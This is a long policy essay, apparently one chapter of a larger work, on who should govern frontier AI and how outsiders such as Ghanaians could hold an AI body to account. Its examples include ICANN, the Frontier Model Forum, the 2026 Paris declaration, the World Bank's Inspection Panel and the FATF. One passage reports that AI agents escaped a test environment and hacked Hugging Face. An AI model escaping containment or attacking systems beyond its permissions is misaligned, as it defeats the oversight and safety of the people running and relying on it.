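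Some American power over ICANN survived Washington's exit, because ICANN is still a Californian company. In 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the registry for .org to an investment firm for more than $1.1 billion, and charities that used .org protested. ICANN's Board refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to. The attorney general, whom only Californians can vote out, thus helped charities in Nairobi get the result they wanted.

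ICANN has been firmer in refusing to cut countries off. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked it to revoke .ru, Russia's country domain. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working everywhere. Its foreign users have better protection against a sudden loss of service than Anthropic's had.

### Who turns up

ICANN once let ordinary users elect directors. In 2000, anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register for an online vote, and each region chose one director.

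| Region | Votes cast |
|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 17,745 |
| Europe | 11,309 |
| North America | 3,449 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 |
| Africa | 130 |

Africa had about 13% of the world's people but cast 0.4% of the votes in ICANN's elections for regional directors, mainly because so few Africans were online. Because seats were assigned by region, Africa still got a director, the Ghanaian computer scientist Nii Quaynor. But this also made a vote in Africa count for 136 times as much as one in Asia-Pacific, and a medium-sized company could have outvoted the continent by registering its staff. ICANN dropped these elections in its 2002 reforms.

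The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has even more open rules. It has no formal members, anyone can join its mailing lists, and working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. But of its 11 chairs between 1986 and 2024, seven were American and four were European.

Engineers from Accra or Phnom Penh were free to take part, but participation takes years of unpaid or employer-paid work in English, and large technology companies can spare people for it. An AI body that relied only on open participation would probably attract much the same people.

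### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six are American. To join, a company has to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. These requirements exclude organizations, such as hospitals, that depend on frontier models but do not develop them.

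Representatives of the member companies sit on the board of the Frontier Model Forum. It publishes technical guidance and helped set up a fund for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum cannot make a member delay a release.

Sharing information is still valuable, because a weakness in one model often exists in others. But people outside the Forum benefit only if a member acts on the information. The report that led to the June 2026 order apparently came from Amazon, which like Anthropic is a member of the Forum, and Anthropic's foreign customers learned of the problem when their service stopped.

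### The Paris declaration

Some of the same companies made promises alongside governments on November 9, 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes a list of signatories.

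| Who | Promise | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | No deadline |
| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format | Nobody is named to judge what is sensitive |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No penalty for leaving something out |
| Developers | Support evaluation by independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
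| Developers | Be able to shut down models they control, even in training | No rule on when to do it |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers safe channels | No deadline |
| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | They only "recognize the need" |
| All signatories | Share warnings of serious incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

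The declaration contains no timetable or penalties. It promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a country with no standards gains nothing from the promise. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it also lacks shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the content but that the declaration would never work without regulators to follow it up.

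Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or safety groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three extra governments may have signed late, since the declaration is open to new signatories, or they may have been listed because they attended. Britain's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention signing anything. Some reports give a figure of seven companies, which is the number whose executives took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

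The wording also varies. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version doesn't. A Ghanaian official who wanted to hold a signatory to its commitments would first have to establish who had signed and what they had signed.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used a little under half of the five leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the promises leave about half of the frontier uncovered even if every signatory keeps them.

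The promise about shutdowns still gives outsiders more than they had before. It covers models that a company is training or using internally, which a foreign government may not know exist. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar cases, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed in Paris.

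### A slowdown among competitors

Those incidents helped prompt a more ambitious idea. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him without helping to fill in the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

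American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among AI developers to slow down could count as one. A plaintiff would have to prove that the developers had made such an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, so a few leaders praising the same idea in public looks like weak evidence. A signed pact to delay new models would be easier to challenge, even if the developers had the best of motives. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court said that this argument should be made to Congress.

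If the companies running a body agree to strict limits, their agreement can start to look like a cartel. A looser agreement carries less legal risk but does little to slow any of them down. Congress could remove the antitrust risk by granting a waiver for safety agreements.

Antitrust law is meant to protect customers, who poorly represent the affected population. A delay in releasing better models hurts subscribers but may help a woman in Accra whose savings a fraudster could steal using the next model. Even foreign customers harmed by the delay would struggle to sue, because American antitrust law generally excludes losses suffered abroad unless they stem from harm to competition in the United States.

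### Knowledge, controls and self-interest

The argument for letting companies lead is that they know the most and can act the fastest. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the UN's AI bodies, told Stokel-Walker that companies have far more expertise than the governments and international organisations meant to keep them in check. Developers see a model months before anyone else, and only they can stop a training run within minutes. A body that excluded them would depend on what they chose to reveal, much as WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks.

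This is a good reason to include developers, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the other members. Companies that choose their own regulators can pick tests that their models pass and set entry conditions that newcomers fail. A slowdown could protect the public and also protect the leading companies from rivals, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was the main purpose. Manufacturers on Gavi's Board have a similar conflict of interest, but they hold only two of its 27 votes, whereas companies hold all the votes at the Frontier Model Forum.

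Altman accepts part of this. At the G7 summit in June he said that "the companies building the most capable systems" should not shape the technology's future alone, and he called for an international forum to set standards for testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Oweke complains that the companies keep asking governments to work together but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions of AI. However, people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the more than 40 founding members of a commission on AI that the ITU launched in July.

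### What an AI body could take from ICANN

The Forum could copy much of ICANN's constitution without asking any government, and lawyers could draft the changes in a few months. It could give separate groups of users, researchers and smaller companies the right to choose directors, and limit how many directors come from one region. It could also let three groups out of five remove a director, and let anyone harmed by its decisions seek binding review, including people in countries with no AI company.

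The Forum's members have little reason to agree to it, though, because no one has the leverage over the Forum that the US government had over ICANN. ICANN's Board accepted the 2016 reform because it wanted something only the government could give, and the government would not give it until the community was satisfied.

The United States was also giving up little. It had hardly ever used its veto over a master list, and keeping the veto made other countries more likely to demand a takeover by the ITU. Control over frontier AI, by contrast, brings military and commercial advantages, and Washington used that control in June within hours of raising a concern.

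ICANN's authority also depends on the incentive network operators everywhere have to use the same list of domain names, because a website that only some people can reach is worth less. A registry that left ICANN would soon lose its customers. AI lacks this shared incentive, so a developer could leave the Forum and keep selling its models.

An antitrust waiver might supply some of the missing leverage. If the companies need the US government's permission to agree on a slowdown, the government can set conditions, as it did for ICANN in 2014. It could refuse the waiver until the companies' body had directors from outside the industry, published its decisions and let foreigners challenge them. In 2014, American officials cared what foreigners thought of the new ICANN because they needed the rest of the world to accept it. They would need a similar reason to insist that a Ghanaian have the right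 to complain about a frontier model.

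## Who could hold an AI body to account, and how

A Ghanaian with a right to complain about a frontier model would still need evidence, someone to judge the complaint, and some prospect that the body at fault would face a penalty. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) say that accountability requires not only a standard, information and penalties, but also general acceptance that the standard is legitimate and that those applying it have the right to judge.

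In this sense, accountability always comes after the act. A president's veto is a check on power because it prevents something, whereas impeachment is a form of accountability because it punishes a president for something already done. Seats, quotas and chambers are mostly checks. A country outside an AI body has none of them, so it depends more on penalties imposed afterwards, and on whether fear of those penalties makes officials more careful beforehand.

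### Answerable to whom?

Under what Grant and Keohane call the *delegation* model, officials answer to whoever entrusted them with power, while under the *participation* model they answer to the people their decisions affect. A national election provides both kinds of accountability, because voters grant power and also live under it.

The two models can conflict internationally. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its board. Grant and Keohane note that senior officials who badly antagonise the US government have to resign, and say this is how delegation should work. But the Bank also talks about empowering poor people, who did not appoint anyone there. When campaigners call the Bank unaccountable, its staff can truthfully reply that they answer to their member states, but neither side has addressed the other's point.

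Under the delegation model, an AI body could be fully accountable to its members without ever consulting anyone in a non-member country such as Ghana. Serving its members better might even leave Ghana worse off. If a quick, shallow test let the members' companies release models sooner, and most of the damage fell outside the member countries, the members could reasonably judge the testers a success.

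The participation model has the boundary problem that Goodin identified. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected entitled people to participate, everyone who buys petrol could take part in OPEC's meetings. They see no global public that could do for an international body what voters do for a government. But the boundary problem is smaller for accountability than for voting, because the victims of an attack usually know who they are afterwards, even though nobody can list in advance everyone a model might hurt.

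### A blackout in Ghana

Suppose 40 states, including the United States but not Ghana, set up an office to test frontier models. In March the office clears a model for release. In June criminals use it to break into the control systems of a Ghanaian electricity company. The power is off for nine days and hospital patients die. The office had never checked whether the model could attack the kind of control software the company uses.

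Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The table applies each to the office.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | Penalty for the office or its staff | Could Ghanaians use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The director, against staff | Lost promotion or job | No |
| Supervisory | Member states, through the board | New limits, a new director | Only by persuading a member |
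| Fiscal | Whoever funds the office | A smaller budget | No |
| Legal | Courts | Damages, limits on its authority | Perhaps in Ghana's own courts |
| Market | Developers and governments that rely on its tests | Lost customers | Barely |
| Peer | Other testing bodies | Lost cooperation | Weakly, through Ghana's cyber agency |
| Reputational | Anyone | Lost trust | Yes |

The director could dismiss the testers who skipped the check. Ghana's government could write to him, but he has a reason to defend the clearance because he approved it. The board could dismiss the director, but Ghana would need a friendly member, such as Nigeria if it had joined, to raise the matter and win a vote.

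Funders have more power than their formal role suggests, as WHO's donors do, but Ghana has no funding to withhold because it doesn't contribute any. Cutting the budget would also make little sense as a punishment, because the office failed by testing too little and would test even less with less money.

The victims could sue the office. The founding treaty would probably give it immunity in its members' courts, as such treaties usually do. Ghana would not have signed the treaty, so a judge there might decide that the office had no immunity, though lawyers disagree about whether international organisations have immunity in states that never accepted it. But an office with no property in Ghana could ignore a judgment against it, and courts in member states would be unlikely to enforce it. The victims could also sue the developer, which would probably cite the clearance in its defence.

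Market pressure affects companies more than it affects a public office. Even if Ghanaians cancelled their subscriptions, the developer would hardly notice and the criminals would remain subscribed. If developers could choose between several testing offices, competition might even favour the most lenient one.

Other testing bodies could refuse to rely on the office's results until it explained itself. Ghana's cyber agency could join them, though its opinion would carry little weight without evidence. The remaining check is publicity, which journalists and campaigners anywhere can use to embarrass an office that depends on trust. Ghanaians could start without anyone's permission. But publicity is haphazard and sometimes inaccurate. Grant and Keohane recall that in 1995 Greenpeace ran a huge campaign against Shell over a North Sea oil installation, then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated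 how much oil was on board.

Most of the mechanisms with the heaviest penalties depend on delegation, so Ghanaians are left with the lighter ones. They are in much the same position with the US government now. Grant and Keohane find that outsiders can consistently use only peer pressure and reputation against a very powerful state, and that neither works well without agreement on what counts as misconduct. An international office would at least have a board and a budget that somebody could threaten. But unless its founders added a mechanism for non-members, Ghana would gain very little from the change.

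### What secrecy takes away

Grant and Keohane thought that information might be the easiest part of accountability to achieve, because it costs little to publish and critics tend to reveal what organisations hide. They saw penalties as the weak point. With frontier models, information could be as hard to secure as penalties.

After the blackout, Ghanaian investigators would want to know what the office had tested, which model the criminals had used, and whether the developer had seen warning signs. The office could refuse to say what it had tested if it used a classified benchmark, as American agencies now plan to do. The best evidence of which model was used is in the developer's records of who asked the model what, but there may be no such records if the criminals ran a downloaded copy on their own machines. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings with one another, but not with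 the electricity company.

Outsiders also can't hold the office to a standard they can't see. If the office published a rule that models must not be able to attack power stations, anyone could see that it had failed if a model attacked one. When the rule is secret, the office can always reply that it followed its procedures, and nobody outside can show otherwise.

### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti's cholera outbreak shows that good information does not guarantee a remedy. In October 2010, sewage from a United Nations camp housing peacekeepers from Nepal carried cholera into a tributary of Haiti's main river. The disease had been absent from Haiti for at least a century, and by 2019 it had caused about 820,000 recorded cases and almost 10,000 deaths. Within a year of the outbreak, scientists outside the UN compared the bacteria's DNA with samples from Nepal and found a nearly perfect match. No laboratory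 could trace damage to a particular AI model with nearly as much confidence.

The UN agreed with Haiti to set up a commission to hear claims against the peacekeeping mission, but it never did. In 2011, lawyers filed claims for about 5,000 victims. The UN refused to consider them in 2013, saying that this would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

The victims then sued in New York. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from lawsuits but obliges it to provide another way to settle private claims. The victims argued that the UN could not keep the immunity while ignoring the obligation. A judge dismissed the case in 2015, and a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016, as canada-haiti.ca's *U.N. criticized for failing on promise to help Haiti cholera victims* recounts. The courts held that the immunity did not depend on whether the UN had met its obligation.

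In December 2016 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to the Haitian people. "We simply did not do enough," he said, according to Atlanta Black Star. He proposed a $400 million programme to fight cholera and help those it had hurt. The victims' lawyer, Brian Concannon, said in canada-haiti.ca's *UN fund to fight cholera in Haiti hovers at 2 percent* that half of the money was at one point meant for victims, as direct payments or projects such as schools and hospitals.

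The UN asked governments for voluntary contributions to its cholera fund for Haiti, and most of the money never came. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the fund had received $21.9 million by the end of 2025. That was about 5% of the goal, and $10 million of it came from the American aid agency USAID. Nobody contributed in 2025, and the year-end balance was 56 cents. The contributions come to about $27 for each recorded cholera case, though donors also paid for cholera work outside the fund.

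The fund sent its money to UN agencies rather than to victims. In 2020, independent UN human rights experts complained that the UN had paid no compensation and had offered little more than symbolic development projects, according to HaitiLibre's *The UN inaction deprives Haitian victims of cholera of justice*. Cholera returned in 2022 after three years without a reported case. By the end of 2023 it had killed another 1,161 people, according to UNDP's *UN Haiti Cholera Response MPTF 2023 Annual Report* (2024).

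Haiti's seat and vote in the UN General Assembly did not get its people a remedy. They had a clear standard to judge the UN by and, fairly soon, the facts, but no one had the power to make the UN pay.

### The fishermen who sued a bank

American courts have since narrowed the immunity of some international organisations. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, helped pay for a coal-fired power station on the coast of Gujarat, India. Fishermen and farmers led by Budha Ismail Jam said the plant had damaged their water, air and fishing grounds. The IFC's own complaints office found that the IFC had supervised the project poorly, but management disputed many of the findings. The villagers sued in Washington, where the IFC is based.

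The IFC relied on a 1945 law that gives international organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was nearly total. Congress later let people sue foreign governments over commercial activities. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019) the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the 1945 law follows the current rule for foreign governments, so organisations lose their immunity where a foreign government would.

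The victory did not help the villagers much, because lower courts then dismissed their case. The commercial exception requires a close enough link to the United States, and the conduct central to the case had taken place in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022.

The ruling would help the victims of the Ghanaian blackout even less. It does not affect an organisation whose own treaty grants broader immunity, such as the UN, and the founders of an AI office could write such a treaty. Even without one, clearing a model looks more like issuing a government licence than doing business. A lawyer could reply that private firms also test models for a fee, but that argument would be hard to win. A body that built frontier models and sold access to them, like Forethought's joint project, would be easier to sue.

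### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank offers a different route to people it may have harmed. Its Board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests in India against dams on the Narmada river. The Panel has three members, works independently of the Bank's management and reports to the Board.

Under the World Bank's *2025 Accountability Resolution* (2025), a group of affected people in the borrowing country, but not a single individual, can ask for an inspection. They must claim that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or is likely to, and they must have raised the problem with the Bank's management first. The Inspection Panel hears from management, decides whether the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate.

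The World Bank's Inspection Panel cannot start an investigation unless the Board agrees. If it finds that the Bank broke its rules, it reports this but has no mandate to recommend a remedy, and management writes an action plan. The Panel cannot stop a project or award anyone money. The World Bank's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), by a task force that reviewed the Bank's complaints bodies, found the Panel's investigations highly professional but its powers weaker than those of similar panels at other development banks. Borrowers do not have to tell local people that the Panel exists.

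By May 2026 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, or about six complaints a year, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). In the 2025 financial year, more than three decades after the Panel was created, its members recommended for the first time checking whether management had carried out an action plan, according to the Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. The case concerned coastal protection in Togo.

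Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction* (2025) examined 2,270 complaints made to the Panel and 15 similar bodies up to 2022. Of the 1,796 closed complaints with usable records, 255 (14%) led to a public promise of action by the bank or its client, and in 174 (10%) somebody reported that the promises had been kept. The most common completed promises were changes to the bank's own procedures, with 109, compared with 35 cash payments.

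These figures do not show that the other 86% of complainants deserved a remedy and missed out. Some complaints were surely weak, others ended in informal settlements that left no record, and Accountability Counsel is an advocacy group that helps people complain. The figures are more useful for showing where complaints fail. Only about a quarter were declared eligible, but more than 80% of those that reached the end of an investigation or mediation produced at least one promise.

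A "completed" status can also be unreliable, because banks often assess their own work. After a geothermal project displaced Maasai families in Kenya, the World Bank's management reported that it had finished every action in its plan, including five extra houses. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed an extra house.

### Downstream of the borrower

The rule about the borrowing country caused trouble in a case that closely resembles the Ghanaian blackout. The World Bank is helping Tajikistan finish the Rogun dam, on a river system that flows on to Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. In February 2025 two people, one from each downstream country, complained that the dam would leave their communities short of water. The Inspection Panel (2025) reports that they asked it to keep their names secret because they feared retaliation, and that a group in Kazakhstan filed the complaint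 because organisations in their own countries were afraid to.

The Inspection Panel visited all three countries and recommended an investigation in June, reasoning that people downstream could be eligible when a project's effects cross a border. In November the Board ruled that the complaint did not meet the eligibility rules and said that it had made no judgement on the merits, according to the Panel's *Sustainable Financing for Rogun Hydropower Project*. The complainants had by then waited more than eight months. The Times of Central Asia reported that the Board ruled this way because only citizens of the country receiving the money may ask for an investigation.

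Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan are both members of the World Bank, but their people had no remedy because the rules only let people in the borrowing country complain, even when a project affects water across the border. An AI office that copied the rule might hear complaints only from the country where the developer is based, which would exclude the Ghanaian company.

The Panel's future is also uncertain. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge it with the Group's other complaints bodies. The World Bank (2026) says the new body will report directly to the boards and that the existing rules apply until it has its own. Critics complain that the public saw the task force's final report only after the vote. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the law professor Danny Bradlow says it is unclear whether the new structure will include a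 truly independent investigative unit. More than 50 campaign groups have asked to help choose the new body's head.

Both sides agree that the complaints bodies help the Bank as well as the complainants. The task force says they help support the Bank's legal immunities. Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a joint statement by critics of the merger, describes the complaints bodies as the answer people get when they ask why the Bank has immunity. The founders of an AI office would want immunity too, and governments could refuse to grant it until the office gave outsiders a way to file complaints.

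### The least an AI body would need

The Ghanaian victims would need a remedy that did not depend on a friendly member state, a waiver of immunity or voluntary donations. Five features seem to be the minimum, and leaving out any of them would bring back one of the failures above.

The office would have to publish reasons for every clearance, halt and access rule. The reasons should state the standard, the broad types of danger tested and any important gaps. If the office had written in March that it had not tested attacks on industrial control systems, the Ghanaian company could have taken precautions and could have shown afterwards that the office knew about the gap.

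Hospitals and governments anywhere would have to be able to file incident reports, and warnings would have to reach non-members at the same time as members. Developers would have to keep usage records for a fixed period and search them when the office asked. If a developer refused, the office could presume that its model was involved in the incident, so that developers would gain nothing by refusing.

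A complaints panel could judge the evidence. It would accept complaints based on where the harm occurred, regardless of where the developer was based, and let organisations file for people who were afraid to give their names. It would need the power to open investigations without the board's permission, since the board could otherwise protect itself. It would also need the power to recommend remedies and check whether they were carried out. Non-members of the AI body could choose one of the three panellists. As with ICANN's reviews, complainants would need help with legal costs.

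The panel's orders could bind only the office. It could require a new test or a public reply, and it could award money from the office's own fund, but it could not order the US government or a developer to do anything. This limits the panel's power, but it is also why the deciding states might accept the arrangement.

A compensation fund would have to collect its money before any harm occurred. If developers paid $5 million for each model the office cleared, and it cleared 20 a year, the fund would hold $400 million after four years, the amount the UN failed to raise for Haiti. A large disaster would still empty it. The international funds for oil spills are financed in a similar way, by levies on companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, but they pay only for damage in member states, a restriction an AI fund would have to drop. Victims should have to show that a cleared model probably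 contributed to their loss, but not that the office was careless, because proving carelessness would take them years.

Finally, the founding agreement should fix a date for an outside review, perhaps every three years, that puts evidence from non-members on the record. Compensation alone could become a routine cost of clearing dangerous models, so at each review the members would also have to vote publicly on whether to keep the director and the complaints rules. If they couldn't agree, the existing rules would stay in force, so that opponents of the complaints panel couldn't abolish it by stalling. A fixed date also makes delay less attractive. The UN took about six years to admit any role in Haiti's cholera epidemic, and nothing in its rules required it to address the question sooner.

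### Cost, delay and leaks

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The Inspection Panel's budget for the 2026 financial year is $5.4 million, and the World Bank Group's three complaints bodies together cost about $25 million, according to the task force. The African Development Bank's complaints body has a budget of $0.9 million, although it works in only one region. Developers spend more than even the largest of these amounts on training a single frontier model.

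An AI office could manage six complaints a year, but it might get far more, particularly as anyone can now use a chatbot to write a hundred in a morning. It would need to screen them, combine those about the same incident and take only cases of serious harm. Screening could become the kind of barrier that stops most complaints to development banks, but publishing every rejection with a reason would help prevent this.

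Complaints need not delay the office's decisions, because they come afterwards. The office could clear or halt a model within hours and defend its choice later. Fear of complaints might still make it too cautious. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank, after years of criticism over big dams, to avoid building even good ones. One answer is to let people complain about refusals as well. A hospital in Lima that lost a useful model in an unjustified halt should have the same right to a hearing as the company in Ghana. The office would then risk a complaint whichever way it erred, though a blackout will still get more publicity than a useful tool that was blocked.

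Leaks are the most serious worry. A report that explains exactly how criminals used a model to shut down a power company is also a set of instructions. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer privately, then publish after about 90 days. The office could likewise warn utilities at once about what to defend, and withhold the method until developers had fixed the weakness. A few reviewers with security clearance could read the full file and publish their conclusion without revealing the evidence.

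Neither answer works perfectly. Some weaknesses in a model have no reliable fix, and nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the method might stay secret for years. Access for non-members would also include North Korea, whose government runs hacking teams. The office could limit detailed warnings to agencies and companies that defend real systems, but someone would have to decide who qualified, and Ghana could be refused again. Ghanaians would also have to trust the reviewers' account of the file, and they would have more reason to if they had helped choose one of the reviewers.

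## Can a small group of states govern for everyone?

Ghanaians could use a complaints panel or a compensation fund only after some group of governments had agreed to set it up, and five governments can usually agree faster than 190. The case for letting a small group decide has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a few states can control frontier AI.
2. A wide membership delays agreement or blocks it.
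3. People outside the group gain from the safety it achieves.
4. People who gain have no complaint about being left out.
5. So a few states may govern frontier AI for everyone.

### Which few states?

A small group of states could halt most frontier AI development, because the United States and China are the only states that can order most frontier developers to stop. Taiwan could slow those developers by withholding chips, and the Netherlands could do so by withholding chipmaking machines. This suggests a group of two to four states, but no existing body has that membership, and China would not accept Taiwan as an equal member.

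The G7 includes the United States but not China, and the 20 countries that launched the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier AI in September 2026 include neither. A group like that leaves out most of humanity and still does not control the technology.

Senior officials from the two deciding states, the United States and China, met on September 20 and promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, writes in IPS Journal that the two countries are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism. A deal between them could do more for safety than a treaty among everyone else, but it would leave the other 191 UN members relying on two rivals to protect them.

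Premise 1 is weaker for release standards, because testing requires people who speak Khmer and people who know the control software in a Ghanaian power station, and a handful of governments will not have all of them.

### Is size what causes delay?

WHO negotiators have already missed one deadline for their annex on sharing pathogens, which fits premise 2. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, likewise argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement on AI would take years and that the companies would carry on in the meantime. Rather than an agreement among fewer states, he wants the European Union and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable.

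Small groups can be slow too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began trying to agree on a nuclear test ban in 1958, and for much of the time they held talks among themselves. They succeeded only in July 1963, when they took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Large groups of states sometimes reach agreements that one member then undoes. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but Ramos says the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States.

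The voting rule matters at least as much as the number of members. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. If everyone must agree, the draft has an 81% chance of passing with four governments and a 0.6% chance with a hundred. If two-thirds of the hundred are enough, it is almost certain to pass. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the point. Still, premise 2 is mostly an argument against giving everyone a veto. Letting Ghana speak and vote would delay decisions much less than letting it block them.

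### Dry fields and closed bridges

Premise 3 is often true, since keeping a dangerous model off the market protects people everywhere. But how much people gain depends on what they can do with the group's warnings. A UN official quoted in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* said that high-income countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A small group could also make outsiders less safe, for instance by letting its companies sell a model abroad that it would not clear at home.

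For premise 4, suppose three farmers build a wall that keeps a river off everyone's fields. A fourth farmer, whose land stays dry, has little reason to complain that she had no vote on the wall. She has good reason to complain if the wall sends the water onto her land, or if the three farmers close the only bridge to anyone whose barn does not meet their standard.

A group of states begins to govern outsiders when it goes beyond restraining its own companies and also decides who may use frontier models or penalises countries that don't follow its rules. If Ghana has to pass a law the group wrote before Ghanaian hospitals can buy a model, the group's rules in effect bind Ghana, so even the all-subjected principle gives Ghanaians a claim to help write them. Premise 4 therefore fails for a group that sets conditions on access or punishes outsiders.

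Even where outsiders benefit, that does not give the group authority over them. In another of Nozick's examples, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, one day each. Nozick argues that even if you have enjoyed listening, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never agreed to the scheme. Other philosophers reply that people do owe a share when the benefit is something everyone needs, such as defence, and protection from a catastrophe would qualify. But owing a fair share does not by itself oblige outsiders to accept whatever share the group chooses.

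### Legitimacy without a world election

A small group might still have a right to make rules if it met some standard short of democracy. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed such a standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They consider a worldwide democracy out of reach for now. They don't think the consent of states is enough either, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones often have little choice. They do require the continuing consent of democratic states, along with four other things:

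- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which at the least means respecting basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must do good that people could not get without it. Its claim weakens if a clearly better alternative is feasible and the costs of switching are reasonable.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must match its own procedures and stated goals.
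- **Openness to challenge.** It must release reliable information, and outsiders must be able to dispute what it does, including whom it answers to.

Suppose the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands set up an office to approve frontier models. It could meet the moral requirement as long as it did not, say, help its members track dissidents. It would easily offer a comparative benefit today, because no international body has power over frontier models. But it could lose that advantage if 60 more countries were ready to join and it could admit them without losing China or the United States. Staying small would then be hard to defend.

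Integrity would probably be harder for the office. If it claimed to protect humanity but tested only for dangers that worried its five members, its conduct would not match its goal. Openness to challenge would conflict with secrecy, as in any body that tests frontier models.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is fairly lenient toward small groups because it does not guarantee any state a seat. Its requirement of continuing consent from democracies protects Dutch voters, who can change their government, but not Ghanaians if Ghana is not a member. Their protection would have to come from the requirement of openness to challenge, so that requirement is the most important one to insist on.

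### The club that lists other countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an example of a small group writing rules for the world. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it began with 16 members. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding, on matters such as checking the identity of bank customers.

In June 2000 the Task Force published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, the Philippines, Nauru, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. None were members. Members told their banks to take extra care with business from these places and threatened to go further. The Task Force listed 23 places in all. Most changed their laws in response, and the last one came off the list in 2006. By then Russia had become a member, but Nauru had not.

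Ghana and Cambodia have both been through the current version of this process, though neither is a member of the Task Force. Ghana was on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring from 2018 to 2021, and Cambodia from 2019 to 2023. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the true effect may be smaller, but even a fraction of that estimate would worry a finance minister.

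Regional bodies came later, starting in the Caribbean in the early 1990s and reaching West Africa by 2000. There are now nine, and together with the Task Force's roughly 40 members they bring more than 200 countries and territories under the recommendations. They help smaller countries because neighbours who know the local banks can carry out the evaluations. They also attend Task Force meetings as associate members. But the Task Force still sets the standard and decides which countries go on the lists, so the regional bodies have expanded participation in the work much more than in the decisions.

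The Task Force has recently made small concessions to outsiders. In 2024, 35 years after its founding, it decided that it would not normally put the least developed countries through the listing process unless they posed a significant risk. It also began inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests.

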